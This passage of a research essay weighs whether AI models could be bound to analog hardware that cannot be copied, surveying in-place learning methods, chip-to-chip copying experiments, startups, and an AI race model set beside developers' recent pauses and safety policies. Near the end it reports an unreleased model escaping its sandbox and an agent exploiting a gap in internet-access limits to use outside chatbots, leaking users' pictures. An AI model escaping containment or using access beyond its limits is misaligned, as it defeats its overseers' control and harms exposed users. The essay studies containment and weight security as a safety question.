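4. Each layer changes its own weights to raise its goodness for the correct pair and lower it for the wrong one.

A layer with goodness *G* and threshold *θ* in effect gives the pair a probability of 1/(1 + exp(*θ* − *G*)) of being correct. Suppose a layer has two units and a threshold of 3. For the correct pair, the activities are 1 and 2, so the goodness is 5 and the probability is 88 percent. For the wrong pair, the activities are 1 and 1.5, so the goodness is 3.25 and the probability is 56 percent. Training would raise the correct pair's probability and lower the wrong pair's.

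To change a weight, the device needs only the signal entering the connection, the activity of the unit the connection leads to, and the goodness of that unit's layer. Unlike in backpropagation, errors about other layers don't multiply into the weight change.

But answering can be slow. The network tries every possible label and picks the one with the highest goodness, so reading a digit takes ten attempts. A language model with a 100,000-token vocabulary would need 100,000 attempts for each token. Ororbia and Mali suggest adding an ordinary forward pass that picks a shortlist of labels to try.

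Other researchers have used forward-forward learning to train optical networks, and Momeni and colleagues review a related method that worked with sound, microwaves and light. They say it is far from clear that methods that train each layer separately can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation uses systems that settle into a state of low energy, as a stretched spring does when released. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes the general method. The system first settles with only the input applied. Then a weak force pulls its output toward the right answer, and it settles again. The difference between each connection's two states determines how that connection should change.

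In a simple example, a spring holds a pointer at position *w* × *x*, where *x* is the input and *w* is an adjustable setting. With *w* = 2 and *x* = 1, the pointer rests at 2, but the correct answer is 3. A second spring with a tenth of the stiffness then pulls the pointer toward 3, moving it to about 2.09. Dividing the movement by 0.1 gives about 0.91, which is close to the true error of 1, so *w* should rise. In a network, the pull on the output spreads through all the connected parts, and each connection gets its own correction.

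In general, if *E* is the system's energy and *β* is the strength of the pull, then

slope of the error with respect to *w* ≈ (∂*E*/∂*w* after the pull − ∂*E*/∂*w* before it)/*β*,

where ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the energy changes with *w*. The estimate improves if the system also settles with a pull in the opposite direction. That would move the pointer to about 1.89, and the two pulled positions together give an error of 1.01.

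A weaker pull gives a better estimate on a perfect device, but it can make the estimate useless on a noisy one. If each reading of the pointer is typically off by 0.01, the difference between two readings is typically off by 0.014. Dividing that difference by a pull of 0.1 gives an estimate with an uncertainty of 0.14, which is tolerable, but dividing it by a pull of 0.01 raises the uncertainty to 1.4, which is larger than the error the device is measuring.

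The comparison is also awkward to build in hardware. Momeni and colleagues describe a D-Wave machine that learned this way to read handwritten digits as accurately as software. It used external memory to hold one state while the machine settled into the other. They cite an estimate that learning through physics could use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs, but equilibrium propagation would save energy only if it worked without external memory or digital processing. Some prototypes therefore couple two copies of the same network to hold both states at once. Any mismatch between the copies would presumably distort the comparison, so this design would again require the precise manufacturing that Hinton hoped to avoid.

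*Lock-in EP* (Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp, 2026) adapts the method to networks of oscillators, which compute by synchronizing with one another. It varies the pull smoothly back and forth at a known frequency, instead of letting the network settle separately for each pull. Each oscillator wobbles in response, and its wobble at that frequency contains the information needed for its correction. Noise and drift at other frequencies largely average out. The pull has to vary much more slowly than the network settles, which limits how fast the network can learn. So far the method has worked only in simulations of shallow networks.

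The largest success of equilibrium propagation is a simulation too. Kerjan and colleagues at the company Rain AI used GPUs to train a 10-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23 percent of test pictures, compared with 12.2 percent with backpropagation. The result suggests that the learning rule can handle much harder tasks than people had tried, at least on a noiseless machine. But the researchers chose a type of network that is easy to simulate, and they don't know whether hardware could run its learning phase efficiently. Physical versions of equilibrium propagation exist only at very small scales.

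### Physics-aware training

A more practical approach runs the forward pass on the device and the backward pass on a digital computer. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021) calls this physics-aware training. The device processes a training example, and the computer compares the device's actual output with the right answer. The computer then uses an approximate digital model of the device to estimate how each setting affected the error, and changes the settings before the next example.

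The digital model doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a device should multiply its input by *w* but actually multiplies it by 1.03 × *w*, and the model leaves out the extra 3 percent. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 3, training in simulation would stop at *w* = 3, and the real device would output 3.09. Physics-aware training uses the measured output of 3.09 and keeps lowering *w* until the real output is 3, at about *w* = 2.91. The model's error makes each step slightly the wrong size, but the steps still go in the right direction.

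Wright and colleagues tested this with laser pulses. They encoded both the data and the adjustable settings in a pulse's spectrum, then sent the pulse through a crystal that changes its color in a complicated way. They used five such steps, with about 250 physical settings in all, to recognize seven spoken vowels. The device got 93 percent right. When the settings came from a simulation instead, it never got more than about 40 percent, even though the simulation was very accurate, because small errors built up from step to step.

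They also trained three systems to read handwritten digits. A vibrating metal plate got 87 percent right and a transistor circuit got 93 percent. A combination of laser pulses and digital processing reached 97 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for the digital part alone.

These were real devices, and the method works on almost any physical system that an engineer can model roughly. But it does little to reduce the energy used in training. In an ordinary network, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a device that used no energy for the forward pass would save only about a third of the total. Simulating complicated physics for the backward pass could easily cancel that saving. Most of the benefit would have to come from inference, after training.

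### The largest demonstrations

Momeni and colleagues mention a physical network with 10,000 settings that learned through physics-aware training. Fan and colleagues measured training speed on NVIDIA GPUs using a model with 2 trillion weights, which is 200 million times the size of that network and 8 billion times the size of the laser network of Wright and colleagues.

Physical hardware has helped to train much larger models. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 1.07 billion weights. They used direct feedback alignment, which mixes the final error with fixed random numbers and sends the result straight to every layer. This feedback is useless at first, but it becomes informative as the network's weights change during training.

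Light is well suited to this mixing. In the optical unit, tiny mirrors imprint the error on a laser beam, the beam scatters through a disordered material, and a camera records the result. The unit can do up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts.

The language model learned from movie dialogue and could consider only 24 tokens at a time, so its sentences had little logical connection. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours using backpropagation. The digital computer had to run alongside the optical unit throughout, so the unit's low power use doesn't show that the run saved energy.

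The approach did better on a climate task with much larger inputs, where a model with 134 million weights was about as accurate as one trained with backpropagation. In a speed test on a network with 96 wide layers, optical training took 13.09 milliseconds per example, about 2 percent less than the 13.39 milliseconds for backpropagation. Wang and colleagues expect a larger advantage for bigger networks.

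The language model has 1.07 billion weights, making it about 1,900 times smaller than the 2-trillion-weight model. It trained on about 1.2 million tokens of text, roughly 1 percent of what the larger model processed in a single round. More importantly for copying, the optical unit did not learn. Its random pattern stayed fixed, and the computer stored all the weights digitally, so the trained model is an ordinary file that can run without the optical unit.

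The largest models trained with physical help can be copied, and the devices that learn in place are tiny, so none of these experiments has combined large scale with knowledge tied to the hardware.

### How hard would copying be?

The writer Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong that the densest, fastest and most efficient circuits need analog connections, and that using them mostly means giving up easy ways to copy what such a device has learned. A critic agreed that this would be harder than copying a file, but expected a few hundred researchers to solve the problem within a few years if anyone needed a solution.

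According to the critic, engineers could add measuring points, or taps, between some of the layers and train a second device to reproduce the signals at each tap. They could also train one machine with readable weights and program all later analog machines from it. Or they could feed test signals into the original device and a second one, and adjust the second one's weights a group at a time until it behaved like the original.

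A rough calculation supports the critic, if the device has enough taps. Suppose a trillion weights sit in a million grids, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Switching on one input at a time and reading all the outputs reveals every weight in a grid after 1,000 tests. The whole device needs a billion tests, which would take about 17 minutes at a million tests per second. If engineers had to repeat each test 100 times because of noise, the job would take 28 hours. They would then have to program the second device and check it the same way.

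Without taps, engineers could see only the device's final outputs, which mix the effects of all the weights. They would probably have to teach the second device from scratch or nearly so. Taps take up space, and reading them precisely takes energy, but the owner needs to use them only when making a copy. This method would also be harder to apply to a design like the laser network, which has no grid of weights to read.

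Cannell largely accepted the critic's point, and thought engineers could probably copy even the most brain-like designs eventually, but that the cost would rise as the designs became more efficient. Another participant in the discussion thought that designs whose weights can't be read would lose anyway, because AI developers need to run the same model on many machines and pool the results.

#### An experiment with three chips

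In *On the Sensitivity of Analog Artificial Neural Network Models to Process Variation* (2024), Afroz, Sayem and colleagues tried to copy trained networks between real analog chips. They took three chips of the same design from one production run and trained them in place to separate two groups of points on a plane. The networks had at most six units in their middle layer and about two dozen weights.

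Copying the weights from one chip to another lowered the accuracy by 30 to 50 percent, often to little better than guessing. The team then adjusted the receiving chip's units to respond more like the original's, and picked the units that matched best. With these changes, the copied networks were right about 75 percent of the time. The receiving chip still needed some training to reach the target of 95 percent.

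How much training it needed depended on what the team could transfer. The table shows the results for chip 2 on the easiest task.

| Starting point for chip 2 | Rounds of training to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 1,873 |
| Weights from chip 3, then matching chip 3 unit by unit | 400 |
| The same, after adjusting and selecting units | 36 |

Matching the chips unit by unit requires a record of what each unit in the original chip does, which makes it much like the critic's proposal to use taps. The experiment therefore supports the critic on a very small scale. It also puts these chips in the second row of the copyability scale (copy with recalibration), even though they had learned in place.

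The best result cut training by 98 percent, but a large fleet would need a bigger reduction. In the earlier cost comparison, an owner of 10,000 machines could spend at most 0.07 percent of the cost of training Grok 4 on teaching each one. The fraction in this experiment was 1.9 percent, so the owner would break even only if the same one-gigawatt center were divided into at most about 370 larger machines. The fraction could be quite different for a large network, and it leaves out the work of adjusting the units. But the experiment shows that copying can be technically easy and still be too expensive to do thousands of times. *Transferable Learning on Analog Neural Network Hardware* similarly argues that retraining millions of small devices around the world would be impractical.

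Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp expect their oscillator method to be most useful for this kind of repair. In their tests, it restored the accuracy of digitally trained networks after moderate disturbances, such as drifting weights or weights stuck at one extreme, but not after larger ones. Any good method of in-place training can therefore make a device easier to copy, because an owner can load roughly correct weights and let the device learn the corrections.

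Designers therefore have some choice over whether a machine's knowledge can be moved. To prevent copying for safety, they could leave out the taps and the circuits for adjusting units. But this would also make it harder for engineers to find faults and replace broken machines.

### Unconventional AI

Unconventional AI is a well-funded startup working on these ideas. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, previously sold one AI company to Intel and another to Databricks. The startup raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion, Nellis (2026) reported for Reuters in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. It aims to build a chip that is 1,000 times as energy-efficient as current ones.

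#### How Un-0 makes a picture

In June 2026 the company released Un-0, a series of image generators based on coupled oscillators. Each oscillator repeats a cycle, and its phase is its position in that cycle. In the standard Kuramoto model of such systems, the phase *θ*ᵢ of oscillator *i* changes at the rate

*ω*ᵢ + the sum over all other oscillators *j* of *K*ᵢⱼ × sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ),

where *ω*ᵢ is its natural speed and *K*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the pull from oscillator *j*. If *K*ᵢⱼ is 0.5 and oscillator *j* is a quarter of a cycle ahead, it speeds up oscillator *i* by 0.5. The pull disappears when the two are in step.

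Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* explains how this produces a picture. Most oscillators start at random phases. A smaller group starts in a pattern representing the kind of image the user wants, such as a train, and pulls the others toward a suitable arrangement. After a while, the system records all the phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

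The six models ran only in simulation, not on an oscillator chip. They have between 1,024 and 16,384 virtual oscillators, according to *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026).

Larger models made better pictures. On a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, the score on small ImageNet pictures fell from 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators to 6.74 with 16,384. In a post quoted by Live Science, Unconventional AI compared Un-0 with the first versions of today's methods and said that conventional generators still make better pictures. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* was more favorable, describing the results as comparable to those of leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Un-0's pictures are tiny, at most 64 pixels on each side.

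#### From simulation to chips

The company has moved faster on hardware than it expected. In June, The Next Web reported that the company had not built a physical chip. It had made a first test chip and nearly finished a second by 26 October, when it announced its purchase of NeuReality, an Israeli chip company that had already developed several AI chips. Rao told Nellis that the original plan was three years of research and five years to a product, and that AI tools had sped up the work. About 40 people from NeuReality are joining to help turn the research into a product.

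This shortens the wait, during which improving digital chips could erase much of the advantage of analog designs. But the thousandfold saving is still a goal and has not been measured. Even if the chip achieves it, a data center would save far less overall unless the rest of the server improved too. Rao plans to build a whole system out of the company's chips, which might help.

#### Can its models move between chips?

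Today's Un-0 models are ordinary files. Anyone can download trained versions from Unconventional's *Un-0* web page and run identical copies on digital computers.

The company has not explained how it would move a model between physical chips, whose oscillators will differ slightly. Suppose two oscillators pull each other with a strength of 0.5, and a manufacturing error makes the natural speed of one 0.1 higher. They will settle about 6 degrees apart instead of in step. With thousands of connected oscillators, such errors could change the output, so each chip would probably need some calibration or brief training in place.

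Unconventional has a strong commercial reason to make that step cheap. It plans to answer many customers' requests over a network, using its own chips, so it will need many chips that run the same model and a way to load that model onto a new chip when one breaks. Its products will therefore most likely be copyable with recalibration, like IBM's and Mythic's analog chips, although the physics inside is quite different.

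### LightOn and Rain AI

The French company LightOn, where many of the researchers behind the 1.07-billion-weight language model worked, is further along with hardware than Unconventional was in June. It has a working optical unit that fits in a standard equipment rack and connects to common AI software. Its hardware assists with training, while Unconventional wants to run finished models on oscillators. LightOn's approach is easier to combine with existing computers, because developers can use the optical unit for the feedback and do everything else digitally.

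Rain AI's researchers have gone further with equilibrium propagation, the method best suited to a machine that learns through its own physics. But they got their largest result on GPUs and set aside the question of how to build the hardware.

All three companies' published models are digital files that their owners can copy exactly. This is partly because new ideas are easiest to test on digital computers, so later products may be different. But none of these companies needs hardware-bound knowledge. They want the energy savings or speed of analog physics, and those would be harder to sell if a model worked on only one device.

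## A model of an AI race, and how leading developers have behaved

The companies that build analog chips have no commercial reason to tie a model's knowledge to one device. A developer that wanted the safety of hardware-bound AI would have to deliberately give up copying while its rivals kept it. A simple mathematical model shows how far ahead a developer must be to do this without falling behind, and the recent behavior of the leading developers gives some idea of how much they will sacrifice for safety.

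### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.
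4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that expected to lose its whole business to the winner would have a high *e* even without any hostility.

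The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, two teams usually differ by more than one point, so a team that drops all its precautions will probably not change which team wins. If *μ* is 0.1, a little recklessness can outweigh any advantage in skill.

### How large a lead pays for safety

Suppose there are two teams, a leader and a rival, who know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is higher by Δ, and it chooses safety *s*. The rival can then do one of two things:

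- It can accept second place. The leader's AI works safely with probability *s*, and that outcome is worth 1 − *e* to the rival, so the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. To get the higher score, it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so it can expect almost *s* − Δ.

The rival has no reason to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to

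Δ ≥ *e* × *s*.

The leader can therefore maintain safety *s* only if its lead is at least enmity times *s*. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader won't choose a lower level, because that would make a disaster more likely without helping it win.

For example, a leader that wants a safety level of 0.8 when enmity is 0.5 needs a lead of 0.4. With that lead, second place is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the rival, and overtaking is worth slightly less than 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the lead were only 0.3, overtaking would be worth almost 0.5. The leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which would double the chance of a disaster from 20 to 40 percent. The leader cuts its precautions because the rival could overtake, even though the rival never does in this example.

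### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues derive the risk of disaster for three situations. Teams may know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
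| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases so do more teams. When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With *n* teams, the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so if *μ* = 1 it falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

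Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take large risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With *μ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

In the model, the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, since a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. But at low enmity, public information can be safer than private information, as the first row of the table shows. Today's developers are somewhere between public and private information, because independent firms quickly test and rank released models but outsiders can't see unreleased ones.

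The race also leaves the teams worse off than they need to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff when capabilities are public:

(1/*n*) × *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1 − *e*) × *S*,

where *S* is the average chance of avoiding a disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, *S* is 0.58 and each team can expect 0.44. If both teams always took full precautions, each could expect 0.75. Both would gain from a promise to be safe, provided that each could trust the other to keep it.

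### Giving up copying is all or nothing

Teams in the race model can adjust their safety by small amounts, but a developer can hardly give up copying gradually. Even if it made some of its machines hardware-bound, a thief or an escaping AI system would need only one copyable version of the same system. The choice is therefore closer to all or nothing, and the race model needs to be changed to reflect that.

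Suppose that choosing hardware-bound AI lowers a team's score by *k* and raises the chance of a safe outcome from *a* to *b*. A leader that is ahead by more than *k* can adopt it and still win. A leader that is ahead by less than *k* has to worry about a rival with copyable AI. The rival can expect *a* if it overtakes and *b*(1 − *e*) if it comes second, so it will hold back only if *b*(1 − *e*) is at least *a*, or

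*e* ≤ 1 − *a*/*b*.

If copyable AI has a 50 percent chance of turning out safe and hardware-bound AI has an 80 percent chance, the rival will let a hardware-bound leader win only when enmity is no higher than 0.375. At an enmity of 0.5, overtaking is worth 0.5 to the rival and second place is worth 0.4, so the rival overtakes. At 0.3, second place is worth 0.56, so the rival prefers to let the leader win.

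Even then, the leader may not adopt hardware-bound AI. That is its best choice only if it expects its rival not to build copyable AI. Otherwise, it has to build copyable AI too or lose. Two teams with modest enmity could therefore both build copyable AI even though both would prefer hardware-bound AI, and a credible assurance from the rival would be enough to change the outcome. With high enmity, an assurance would not be enough, because the rival would gain by breaking it.

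The change also affects how much safety a developer with a short lead can maintain. In the original model, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can still maintain a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. In the modified model, a leader facing a hostile rival can maintain no safety at all if its lead is even slightly smaller than *k*. A developer with a short lead might therefore adopt many ordinary precautions and still refuse to give up copying.

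Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward technologies that offer little reward for taking risks. Hardware-bound AI does badly by this test as long as copyable AI is available, because any team that goes back to copying gains all of *k* at once.

### What the model leaves out

#### Several winners and repeated choices

The model has one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the real market, a company with the second-best AI still has customers, so a company that gives up a little capability to take precautions loses only some of its sales. Companies therefore lose less by taking precautions than they do in the model. But the leader's precautions are also less effective, because a less careful company can release a dangerous system a few months later.

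The model also treats the race as a single decision, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds. In that race, safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at normal speed, while unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose a safe developer needs 30 rounds to finish, and an unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast but has a 3 percent chance of a setback in each round. The unsafe developer would need 20 rounds, but would have only a 54 percent chance of completing them without a setback.

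In a race like this, a developer has a selfish reason to guard against setbacks such as the theft of its weights. But a developer that feared theft would have to weigh the loss of the ability to copy a hardware-bound model against the cost of better security for an ordinary weight file.

#### A negative safety tax

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always lowers a team's score. If hardware-bound machines were cheaper overall, *k* would be negative and a team would raise its score by adopting them. Even teams with the highest enmity would then choose hardware-bound AI, and it would spread without an agreement.

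This would be hard to achieve. In the earlier cost comparison, the owner of a large fleet could spend only a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run on teaching each machine, though an operator limited by its power supply could spend more. So *k* could be negative for a developer who can't get more electricity and positive for its rivals, and only that developer would have a reason to switch.

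### How long the leads are

The size of the lead matters a great deal in the model. Among real developers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with Artificial Analysis on October 28, 2026, when only selected users had access to it, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had replaced it by November 17. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

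Models that anyone can download are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The gap may be larger for particular skills, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased models.

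If that gap persists, a leader that switched to hardware-bound AI would protect the world from escaped or stolen models of a given ability for only a few months. After that, anyone could download a copyable model about as capable. The leader would still face the disadvantages of hardware-bound AI long after most of the public benefit had ended.

Short leads also mean that somebody is usually just behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the players' decisions.

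This supports the idea that the threat comes from the team that is behind, although volunteers in a game have much less at stake than companies. The players' responses to each other also suggest that one player's restraint might encourage restraint in others, which can't happen in a race with only one decision.

### What developers have given up

#### Anthropic

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the weights and improve the models' alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions and values. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), no safety or security incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees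 to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had already restricted some access. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is on general sale, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This restriction probably costs Anthropic some sales, but it can still sell Fable and run as many copies of both as it likes.

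Anthropic has set itself a waiting period about a fifth as long as the one it wants the law to impose on all developers. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models. Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the period. Amodei wants a legal requirement of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

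Restraint can also have rewards that are not included in the race model. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors like delays, because rumors of an Anthropic code-breaking breakthrough had spread over the same weekend. But it suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

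In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another reward. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it works best for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

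A rival can copy a practice that requires little sacrifice to compete for staff, but it would be much less likely to give up weight sharing for that reason. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI slowed down after problems with its own models. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training on August 18 and moved resources to safety, after another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause covered OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains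 a model by rewarding successful attempts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which weakened its competitive position. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) links that decision to a series of security incidents. In one of them, an AI agent found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and used public chatbot services, which leaked users' pictures.

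These pauses fit the race with setbacks better than the original model, because the incidents threatened OpenAI itself. They are also evidence that a developer might accept the drawbacks of a design that made escape harder, although stricter sandboxes and network controls are a much smaller sacrifice than giving up copying.

OpenAI's leaders would also prefer to slow down together with their rivals. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival developers would join, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In late November, Altman and Greg Brockman called for common safety standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. They also proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the industry could raise as its confidence in safety grew.

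The developers would have to agree on how to measure that limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses some of the gains from models that reason step by step. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* also stresses how hard it will be to get all the leading developers to agree.

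#### What a pause buys

A pause gives researchers time to make existing systems safer before more capable ones arrive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe only while its capability stays below the level its developer can handle safely. Safety research raises that level, and restraint slows the growth in capability. Racing weakens restraint and leaves less time for research at each level of capability.

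Hardware-bound AI would be a kind of built-in restraint, because each new machine would have to learn before it could work. A developer that filled its data centers with machines that can't share what they learn could not reverse that decision as easily as an ordinary pause, which it can end at any time.

### What happens if a rival is careless

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the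 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Some of the remaining commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
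- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment closely resembles the result of the race model, in which the leader can prioritize safety only while it is ahead. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has met its threshold for such an acceleration. But with rivals only weeks or months behind, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

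None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to hold back if a close rival is careless. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and its six-week delay shows that it sometimes does more than its policy requires.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its set of safety rules, to say that it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The rule may soon change, because OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

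A developer can stay slightly more careful than a careless rival by testing for longer or blocking more requests, but it has no comparable way to be slightly more hardware-bound. This kind of rule would therefore hardly protect a decision to give up copying.

GovAI's review of Anthropic's policy change, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to make commitments it won't keep. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both companies have in effect told their rivals that their restraint is conditional, which makes it less likely that either would accept a large and lasting disadvantage alone.

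### Is the safety tax small enough to ignore?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) argues that ordinary safety rules cost too little to decide a race. He considers laws that would make companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He estimates that two nonprofits that do such tests have annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million, so he allows $25 million for a large company to do the same. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 to $75 billion to train, so the tests would be about a thousandth of the total.

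People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delays would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested an estimate of 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and ways to verify where chips are. The combined 2 percent would reduce a country's tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold.

His figure for the training cost looks high next to the estimate of $3 to $5 billion by Cisco's president. But even for a $5 billion run, $25 million would be only half a percent of the cost. The companies' estimate of 1 percent is harder to check, because it depends on delays that vary by rule.

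#### From percentages to months

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that measure, a cost increase by a factor of *x* corresponds to a delay of log₁₀(*x*) times one to two years. Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls tenfold in about 11 months, which gives a similar conversion.

The table applies this rule to the earlier fleet of 10,000 machines. It assumes that hardware-bound computing costs as much as digital computing, apart from the teaching.

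| Choice | Cost compared with the usual approach | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety rules | 1.02 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Hardware-bound, teaching takes 0.1% of the original training | 1.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Hardware-bound, teaching takes 1% | 2.1 times | 4 to 8 months |
| Hardware-bound, every machine learns from scratch | 115 times | 2 to 4 years |

These figures are rough. Alexander's percentage applies to training runs, while the others apply to the whole cost of a fleet over five years. Lower electricity bills and smaller buildings would also make the hardware-bound fleets slightly cheaper. But the range is wide enough to show that his argument about ordinary safety rules doesn't extend to giving up copying. Those rules would use up a few days of a lead that lasts weeks or months, while giving up copying would use up the entire lead, and probably more, unless engineers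 could teach each machine for well under 1 percent of the original cost.

Alexander considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules, each adding 10 percent. Together they would double the cost of training and halve a tenfold advantage, which he concedes might tip a close race. Hardware-bound machines with 1 percent teaching would cost slightly more than all ten rules together.

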